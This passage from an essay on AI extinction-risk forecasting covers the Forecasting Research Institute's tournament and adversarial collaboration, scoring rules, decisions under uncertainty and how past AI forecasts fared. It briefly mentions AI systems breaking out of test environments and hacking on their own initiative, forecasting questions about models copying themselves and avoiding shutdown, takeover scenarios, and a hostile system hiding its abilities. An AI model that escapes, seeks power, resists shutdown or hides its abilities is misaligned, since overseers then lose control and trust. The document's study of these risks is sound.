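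The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written explanations contained the kind of speculation anyone might offer about superintelligence, such as that an AI system might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. In their view, a strong forecasting record does not make such estimates reliable. Someone who was good at predicting elections would still need to give evidence for a claim that aliens would land within a year.

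Some sceptics go further and say that a probability is invalid unless the event has happened before and its mechanism is known. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, attributes this argument to only two speakers. By that standard, engineers could not have given any probability of success for the first crewed Moon landing, although they had good reasons to think some plans riskier than others. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of unique events to restrict people's freedom, but not to such probabilities in principle or to their use by companies and academics. A ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download, for example, would heavily burden the companies and researchers who rely on them, who could fairly ask for a better reason than a forecaster's intuition.

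The view that no estimate is reliable enough to guide policy is partly a claim about political legitimacy, so a person could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still reject it. Governments also impose burdens on people on the basis of disputed judgements about military threats, often with poor evidence.

### Are the estimates too high?

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of existential risk are inflated, and that nobody could tell from forecasters' scores. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives an answer below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, they would need around a hundred million questions for a 95% chance of showing who was better. With the Brier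 score, they would need around a trillion. The 1% minimum changes only about one answer in a hundred, and only slightly, so luck on the other questions hides its effect unless there are very many questions.

These numbers are enormous because the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their luck on the other 99% of questions would be identical and would cancel out. About a hundred thousand questions would then be enough, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. An organiser could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks, at least for events that happen often enough to count. But this would not show whether a forecaster had exaggerated the risk of extinction.

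Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring rules encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. They infer that someone with only a rough idea of the risk should report a figure towards the top of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks that 0.001%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible gets the best expected score by reporting the mean, about 3.4%, even though the middle value is 0.1%. But the mean is the right answer here, because if three urns held black balls in those proportions and someone drew a ball from an urn picked at random, the chance of it being black would be about 3.4%.

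Research on how people handle probabilities in general provides better evidence for inflation. People tend to overestimate the probability of rare events and to avoid answers close to 0% or 100%, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*. Who takes part could also skew the results in either direction. Ezra Karger told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that three superforecasters declined to join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks and preferred to do something else. He added that the most worried experts may also have stayed away, to work on reducing the risks.

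Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons estimates might be too low. They think people who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof and so must show that their numbers are not inflated. A reader cannot use this rule to judge whether the true risk is above or below the published estimates, though it may be fair in a political debate.

### Trans-science

In his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, named this kind of problem "trans-science", meaning questions that people can ask in scientific terms but cannot answer by scientific methods. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation causes mutations. Scientists would need about 8 billion mice to determine by direct experiment whether 150 millirems raised the mutation rate by half a per cent. Another was the chance of a catastrophic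 accident at a nuclear reactor, which nobody could measure directly without running about a thousand reactors for ten thousand years.

Extinction from AI is even harder to test scientifically, because nobody could repeat the experiment. Weinberg still wanted scientists to speak about such questions, but he wanted them to say where the science ends and the public to help decide what to do beyond that point. By that standard, an AI researcher can report as a scientist that a model broke out of its test environment. The same researcher's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction goes beyond the science, so other citizens are entitled to dispute it.

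The journalist Amanda Shendruk thinks the public often misses this boundary. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) responded to Evan Hubinger's warning by calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that his number rests only on his reputation, whereas rain forecasts draw on physics and centuries of weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash are based on a hundred years of flying. Averaging several estimates like his, she argues, produces another number with no basis.

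Shendruk's own account also shows how easily a percentage can be separated from the period it covers. She quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade" but then gives his estimate as the chance of destruction by 2030, a period less than half as long. Her other complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as fraud with faked videos of politicians. She cites a database of more than 1,600 incidents, which she admits is very imprecise. These incidents are a good reason to act on present harms, but they do not make extinction less likely, and a legislature can deal with both.

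### One in fifty or one in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's own data give reason to doubt these estimates. Alongside its tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%.

The institute then asked the same group a different version of the question. It showed them examples of known probabilities, including the chance that a coin lands on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and the chance that a newborn will become president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in the missing number in "1 in X".

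| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the results do not show how much each mattered. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a "5% chance" less alarming than "1 in 20". That effect of format is probably far too small to explain a gap of several hundred thousandfold, and a later test suggests that the examples mattered more. When the researchers removed the examples with the lowest probabilities, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger says these people may be bad at judging small probabilities, or may only have wanted to say that the risk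 is very low.

If so, many of them never had a number in mind. They thought extinction was unlikely and chose a figure that sounded unlikely in the format they were given, which was around 2% when they answered in percentages and one in many millions when they saw a list that included lightning strikes. Lina Khan may have done something similar when, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, she told *The New York Times* that she had to be an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

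The lower answers deserve equal caution. Examples can make people more accurate, but they can also give people a number to copy. In the same interview, Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000. The right answer is about one in 50,000, so the comparison made her guess much more accurate. Nobody can check in the same way whether such comparisons improved the estimates of extinction risk.

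Wording effects among AI researchers were much smaller, but Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. His colleague Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment on rare events with known probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers. Better questions might therefore reduce the errors caused by format, but they would not provide the missing evidence about superintelligence.

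### When the argument might be wrong

A risk of one in 30 million would need an extraordinarily reliable argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why with the example of a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The reader also has to allow for a flaw:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

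Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. This makes up nearly all of the overall risk, which is about a thousand times the report's figure.

One in a thousand is a low estimate of how often scientific arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results. The same problem arose when people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.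 *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider may well be that safe, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small.

The formula is a problem for people who say the risk from AI is practically zero. A computer scientist might be 95% sure that language models can never lead to superintelligence, and put the risk at one in a million if that is right and 10% if it is wrong. Their overall estimate should then be about 0.5%, which is 5,000 times one in a million. The formula also lowers estimates close to 100%. If Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% rests on an argument with a 10% chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 20% in that case, the overall estimate falls to about 92%.

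Independent arguments can reduce the allowance for error. If two unrelated arguments both show that something is safe, and each has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Sceptics about AI risk could try to show separately that superintelligence is far off and that people could control it. However, if both arguments assumed that future systems will resemble today's, both might fail if that assumption were wrong.

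Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters must allow for error in this way, but they see this as further evidence for their view. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, or how high the risk would be if it were, so somebody has to guess both numbers. The formula therefore gives good grounds for rejecting 0% and 99.99% but very little help in choosing between 0.5% and 10%.

### Doing nothing is also a choice

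Defenders of rough estimates reply that governments cannot wait for good ones. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials to cite, had warned against launching it in cold weather. The paper argues that imprecise, disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. The comparison is limited because the engineers had seen damage to the same seals on earlier flights, and postponing a launch means giving up much less than halting a technology does. But NASA's managers still had to decide whether to launch, whatever they thought of the evidence.

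A government that refuses to estimate the risk may act as if it were close to zero. Suppose a safety measure costs £1 billion and would cut the risk of a catastrophe costing £1,000 billion by a tenth. The measure is worth buying if the risk without it is above 1%. A minister who rejects it because nobody knows the probability makes the same decision as one who is sure the risk is below 1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the two ministers believe different things, just as a jury can acquit someone without believing they are innocent. That is true, but criminal courts require strong proof because people have decided that convicting the innocent is worse than freeing the guilty. AI policy would need a similar comparison between the harm of needless restrictions and the harm of a catastrophe that restrictions would have prevented. That comparison is hard to make without some idea of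 how likely the catastrophe is.

The essay makes such judgements itself, saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. One commenter asked how this could be known if the risk is so uncertain. Another supported the essay, arguing that it is unclear what a forecaster should assume when estimating the risk "without" safety work. An asteroid's course does not depend on us, and we can say roughly what the climate would do if nobody tried to limit warming. AI has no such obvious starting point, because companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful.

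### Using a range

Someone who doesn't know enough to give a single probability can give an imprecise one, which is a range such as 0.3% to 3%, without claiming that any figure within it is more likely than another. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if some event happens. A person with a precise probability of 2% would buy it for anything less than £2 and sell it for anything more. A person whose probability is 0.3% to 3% would buy below 30p, sell above £3, and decline to trade at any price in between, a gap that reflects how little they know. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) makes a related proposal that weather forecasters publish odds instead of probabilities when their models are unreliable.

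Even a wide range of probability estimates can be enough to make some decisions. The table uses the same £1,000 billion catastrophe and three measures that would each prevent a tenth of the risk. Its two probabilities are close to the superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates for extinction.

| Cost of measure | Expected saving if the risk is 0.3% | Expected saving if the risk is 3% | Worth buying? |
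|---|---|---|---|
| £0.1 billion | £0.3 billion | £3 billion | Yes, at both |
| £1 billion | £0.3 billion | £3 billion | Only at 3% |
| £5 billion | £0.3 billion | £3 billion | No, at neither |

Someone who cannot choose between the superforecasters and the experts can still adopt the cheapest measure and reject the most expensive. Only the decision about the middle one depends on which group is right. Karger recommends this kind of check, and says that anyone whose conclusion depends on whether the risk is 0.3% or 3% should be less confident in that conclusion.

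The method has two weaknesses. Someone still has to choose the ends of the range, and if they include the public's one in 30 million and Yampolskiy's 99.99%, hardly any policy will get the same result at both ends. The range also doesn't settle cases like the £1 billion measure, which a cautious government would fund and a government worried about waste would not, so people need a further rule for those.

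The £1,000 billion is also far too low for human extinction, and any figure would be disputed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that multiplying a probability by a loss does not establish what humanity's future is worth. If the loss includes everyone who might ever be born, even a tiny risk seems to justify almost any sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward could be infinite. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people actually give for AI are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the problem remains even for ordinary catastrophes, because a 1% chance of billions of deaths could appear to justify stopping AI development.

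### What each side would have governments do

Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to address the risk, by adopting policies that suit a range of possible risk levels and would do some good even if the risk were negligible, and by responding faster to new evidence. *AI as Normal Technology* later called this approach resilience. They think officials should disregard surveys that merely combine researchers' guesses, and that forecasters should explain how they reached their numbers. They also consider forecasts of nearer events useful, such as how AI changes people's work or how much armed forces spend on it, because those forecasts can be scored.

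Any measure whose only benefit is to prevent extinction fails their test, however cheap it is and however high the risk may really be, because it would do no good if the risk were negligible. The commenter who questioned their confidence made a similar point by asking whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high.

People who accept rough probabilities would apply both tests. They would approve an expensive measure if it looked worthwhile across most of the credible range, and some would pay for one that was worthwhile only near the top of that range, as insurance. Hinton seems to reason this way. He calls the numbers guesses, but he thinks the danger is serious enough for governments to regulate AI together.

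The two camps may still agree on many policies. Karger thinks people whose estimates differ tenfold might support many of the same measures, such as making companies legally liable for harm their AI systems cause, though the tournament did not test this. Agreement is hardest on measures that cost little to prepare but would cost a lot to use. For example, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools that would let countries slow AI development together. Building those tools would cost far less than a slowdown, but they are of little use to a government that has already ruled one out.

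## Why argument and shared evidence have not closed the gap

In the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion did not bring superforecasters and experts closer together, although people who disagree about a fact usually move closer once they have compared what they know. Perhaps the two groups never properly heard each other's arguments. They may instead expect different events over the next few years, in which case the outcomes will settle the disagreement. Or they may start from different assumptions about how the world works, which no single event is likely to overturn.

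*Why They Disagree*, an analysis of opinions about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts disagreements into those about definitions, facts, causes, and morals. Disagreements about definitions should be the easiest to remove, so one way to study the others is to give people a shared definition and let them argue.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasoning well. The institute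 expected the worried participants to put the risk above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Because the institute chose participants for their disagreement, the size of the gap between them is not evidence of how much opinion differs in general.

Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, fewer than a million people remain or the world economy produces less than $1 trillion a year. This is narrower than the usual definition because it excludes a world in which AI rules over billions of people.

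The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Both groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each participant had a call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for evidence that might change them. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

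| | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |

The last row rules out the idea that the groups differed only over whether a few people in remote places would survive.

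Much of the small movement had little to do with the other side's arguments. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4 more seriously than they had expected. Another moved ten percentage points from extinction to a takeover that leaves people alive, which lowers the estimate in the table even though humanity still loses control. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One sceptic realised that events in the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards, so they immediately multiplied it by ten. This was sound reasoning, since anyone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

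At the end, participants listed the best arguments for each side, and the lists largely matched. The sceptics knew about instrumental convergence and the speed of AI progress, and the worried participants knew how hard it would be to kill everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence in their summary, and strong evidence in their conclusion, that misunderstanding is not the cause of the gap. Moderate seems right, because a person can repeat an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

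Most scholars in other fields who took part in adversarial collaborations also did not report a simple change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said the collaboration had shifted beliefs, 24% said it had not, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

### The Harvard audience

Argument can change the views of people who are new to the subject. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the case he and Yudkowsky make in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Afterward, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models may understand human values well because they learn from human writing. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

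For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. They adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment to assume largely unimpeded development. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the seven answer bands, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved up a whole band, from 40–60% to 60–80%, but this overstates the change, because 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

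| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Gave a higher answer | Gave a lower answer | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew the arguments best changed their estimates least, as the 2023 project would lead us to expect. Only two experts, 20% of the total, became less worried. Before the event, people more familiar with the arguments did not give higher estimates, and afterwards the less familiar people gave the higher ones. Field's 2025 survey found the opposite, with more concern among people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety.

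The audience had chosen to attend a talk arguing that AI might kill everyone, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or more. The starting mean of about 50% therefore describes people who go to such talks, and sceptical engineers might not have changed their estimates at all. Some people may also have given higher answers out of politeness to the speaker, who was a co-author of the study. No comparison group heard a sceptic, so nobody knows whether an equally good sceptical talk would have lowered the estimates by as much. The researchers also did not check whether the change lasted.

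### How to measure whether a question narrows disagreement

New evidence might still reduce disagreement among people who already know the arguments. Participants in the 2023 project looked for "cruxes", meaning questions whose answers should be known by 2030 and would change their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour each. Participants estimated the chance that each answer would be yes, and the chance of catastrophe if it was. Those figures and their original estimate of catastrophe determine the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

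Rosenberg and colleagues measure how much a question would teach one person by its "value of information", and how much closer it would bring two people by its "value of discrimination". For the second, they need a measure of disagreement. If one person's probability is *p* and the other's is *q*, their measure works out as

*D* = (*p* − *q*) × log[odds(*p*) / odds(*q*)]

A question's value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement expected once the answer is known:

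*D*(now) − [*w* × *D*(if yes) + (1 − *w*) × *D*(if no)]

Here *w* is the chance of a yes, calculated from the geometric mean of the two people's odds. A positive result means the two people should expect to end up closer together, and a negative result means they should expect to end up further apart.

The best question for narrowing disagreement was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The table shows a typical pair of opponents, using the names Rosenberg and colleagues gave them.

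| | Chance of yes | Catastrophe, now | Catastrophe, if yes | Catastrophe, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, worried | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The combined chance of a yes answer is about 22%, so the average future gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. Learning the answer to the best question would therefore narrow the 23-point gap by only about one point on average. On the logarithmic measure, it would remove 5.35% of the disagreement.

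A yes would push Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect to end up closer only because a no is more likely and would reassure Yael. Evidence can push two people further apart even when they agree completely about what it means. It multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so if one person's odds start 200 times higher than the other's, they stay 200 times higher. The next table applies this to the final medians of 0.12% and 20%.

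| Shared evidence | Sceptic | Worried participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 points |
| Ten times likelier if no catastrophe is coming | 0.012% | 2.4% | 2.4 points |
| Ten times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 1.2% | 71% | 70 points |
| A thousand times likelier if a catastrophe is coming | 55% | 99.6% | 45 points |

Moderately alarming news can therefore make a public argument worse without anyone being unreasonable.

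### Which answers would change minds

The figures below are medians, so those in a single row may come from different people. All the questions have a deadline of about 2030.

| Question | Chance of yes: worried, sceptics | Worried: catastrophe if yes, if no | Sceptics: catastrophe if yes, if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three abilities | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1%, 0.1% |
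| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20%, 3% | 6%, 32% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters' median estimate reaches 5% | 30%, 5% | 28%, 17% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5%, 2% | 40%, 19% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10%, 20% | 20%, 24% | 0.12%, 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25%, 10% | 25%, 25% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

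Each group would learn most from finding out whether people it already trusted had changed their minds. If well-known alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried participants would too, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change their estimates at all. Participants probably assumed that people who reason well change their minds only for good reasons. But they disagreed about who reasons well, so asking whose judgement should count cannot settle the dispute about risk.

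People can draw opposite conclusions from the same clear result. If METR found the three abilities, one worried participant would cut an estimate of 60% to 3%, because a hostile system would probably either hide them or use them to take over, so one that displayed them was probably safe. Five others would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points. Participants also disagreed about what it would mean if world output grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten thought this would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no connection. Some took such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had learned to control it.

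These conditional forecasts are fragile. When worried participants spent ten minutes on a question about two increasingly deadly AI disasters, their median estimate of existential catastrophe if both happened was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, their median was 17%, which was below their starting estimate. Each group had only 11 people, so most of the question rankings could also be due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues tested this, however, the question about alignment researchers stayed near the top for the worried group.

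### The question that AI has already answered

One question was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, a Millennium Prize problem, or the Collatz conjecture. The answer is yes. In September 2026, Live Science reported, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. Under the project's rules, a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers makes the formal decision.

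Both groups had thought this advance in AI's mathematical ability unlikely, though the sceptics had given it a higher probability than the worried participants had. By their own forecasts, it should barely change either group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. A surprising advance in AI can therefore have almost no effect on the dispute, because the sceptics' case never depended on AI being bad at mathematics.

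Nearly all the other questions also have a deadline of about 2030, although they could resolve yes sooner. The 2026 break-outs from test environments are relevant to the METR question but don't settle it, because a yes requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. The break-outs are also relevant to a question about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power. A system that hacks on its own initiative counts as seeking power under that question's rules, but redesigning the test environment would not count as disabling the system.

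### Agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a much longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in typical well-being below 4 on a scale of 0 to 10.

| When a bad outcome first happens | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
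| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole period, the worried participants put the risk at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues see this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over longer periods. The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each row is a separate median.

But the two groups may have had different disasters in mind. For the years before 2100, the institute asked about each outcome separately. The worried participants' medians add up to about 15% for extinction and 8% for the other outcomes. The sceptics' add up to less than 0.1% for extinction and 7.5% for the others, mostly widespread misery. Adding medians gives only a rough guide. The institute did not ask for the same breakdown after 2100, so the sceptics' 30% could mostly reflect bad futures in which humanity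 survives.

The groups also nearly agreed on how likely powerful AI was by 2100. The worried participants gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that AI would by then outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 for the worried participants and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

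In later interviews and written comments, sceptics said they expected this delay of centuries because a long tail of important tasks would still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and because robots would improve more slowly than software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% among the worried participants. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that institutions limit how fast any technology can change society.

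### Different starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims are extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that a species that had lasted hundreds of thousands of years would die out within a lifetime. The worried participants found it stranger to suppose that humans would survive alongside something much more intelligent, given how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

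The sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for disaster, as Carlsmith does, while the worried participants more often asked, as Lifland would, how many things had to go right to avoid it. The worried participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Each side knew that its way of reasoning had failed before. Convincing theories have predicted upheavals that never came, and people who expected gradual change have sometimes been wrong.

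Rosenberg and colleagues do not know where these habits come from. They noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and wonder whether personality plays a part, but this is little more than a guess. A more useful test would be whether people who trust long theoretical arguments make better or worse forecasts on other subjects.

Moral differences seem to have mattered less. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high. One wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance.

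### What evidence could settle soon

By the end of 2030, evaluators should know much more about whether AI systems can copy themselves and resist being shut down, and it should be clear whether AI can speed up its own development. Another of the better questions for narrowing the gap was whether the computing power needed for the best performance in some major area of AI would fall a hundredfold within a month. The worried participants gave this a 15% chance by 2030, and the sceptics 2%.

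The answers would probably close a small part of the gap. The institute did not ask how participants would respond to several answers together, and the 5% from the METR question cannot simply be added to the effects of other questions, because many of the same developments would affect all the answers. Alarming answers can arrive early and may widen the gap, while most of the expected narrowing depends on the answer being no, which nobody can confirm until the deadline passes.

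The larger disagreement is about how quickly and how completely AI can take over once it surpasses people at most mental work. The worried participants have made the riskier prediction, with a median date of 2045 against the sceptics' 2450. If such AI were common by 2035 and people were still firmly in charge in 2060, the earlier date would look badly wrong, but the later one would still be almost four centuries away. A takeover by AI in the 2040s would refute the sceptics just as clearly, but too late to be of much use.

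## Whose forecasts about AI have come true

Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2045 or 2450, but people have made many predictions about AI whose deadlines have passed. If one group had been right much more often than the others, a layperson would have some reason to trust its forecasts about catastrophe. How strong that reason is would depend on how similar the past questions are to the question of catastrophe.

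### Calibration and the Brier score

Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time, the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and so on. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a place where it rains one day in five, for example, someone who says 20% every morning is perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which IARPA used in its tournament, rewards both skills.

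| Forecasts | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 20% for all ten events | 0.320 |
| 90% for four events, two of which happen, and 0% for the other six | 0.328 |

The person who said 20% every time was calibrated but gave no hint about which events to expect. The other person usefully narrowed ten events down to four, but lost the benefit by being overconfident. Saying 50% for those four would have lowered the score to 0.20.

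Surveys of AI researchers often ask for dates instead of probabilities. The median dates are well calibrated if about half of the events happen earlier and half later. By this test, the 352 experts who answered a 2016 survey did very well. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that they placed six of twelve milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% ranges, because AI had still not beaten people at the video game Angry Birds.

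### The tournament's early questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the 2022 tournament had answers, including four about what AI systems could do. Three of these were about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI: MATH (competition problems for school pupils), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

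| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts and the superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on all four questions. The four results are correlated, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and anybody who missed that would have missed all four. A single result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by a factor of between two and four, and four independent results would together favour them by a factor of about 65. The weight of the evidence therefore lies somewhere between those figures.

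The experts' lead disappears when other subjects are included. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, partly because experts overestimated progress in green technology by more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

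In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were closer to the truth in the field where progress was fast. They may have done better on AI partly because specialists tend to be optimistic about how quickly their subjects will advance.

Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Such rules are hard to beat on many of the questions, which were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

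Accuracy on these questions was not clearly linked to estimates of existential risk, from AI or anything else. But there were only 38 questions, few of them about AI, so a modest link could have gone undetected.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, is more critical of superforecasters. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and in October 2026 he checked his own and other people's forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. He found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, a forecast of six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

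Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
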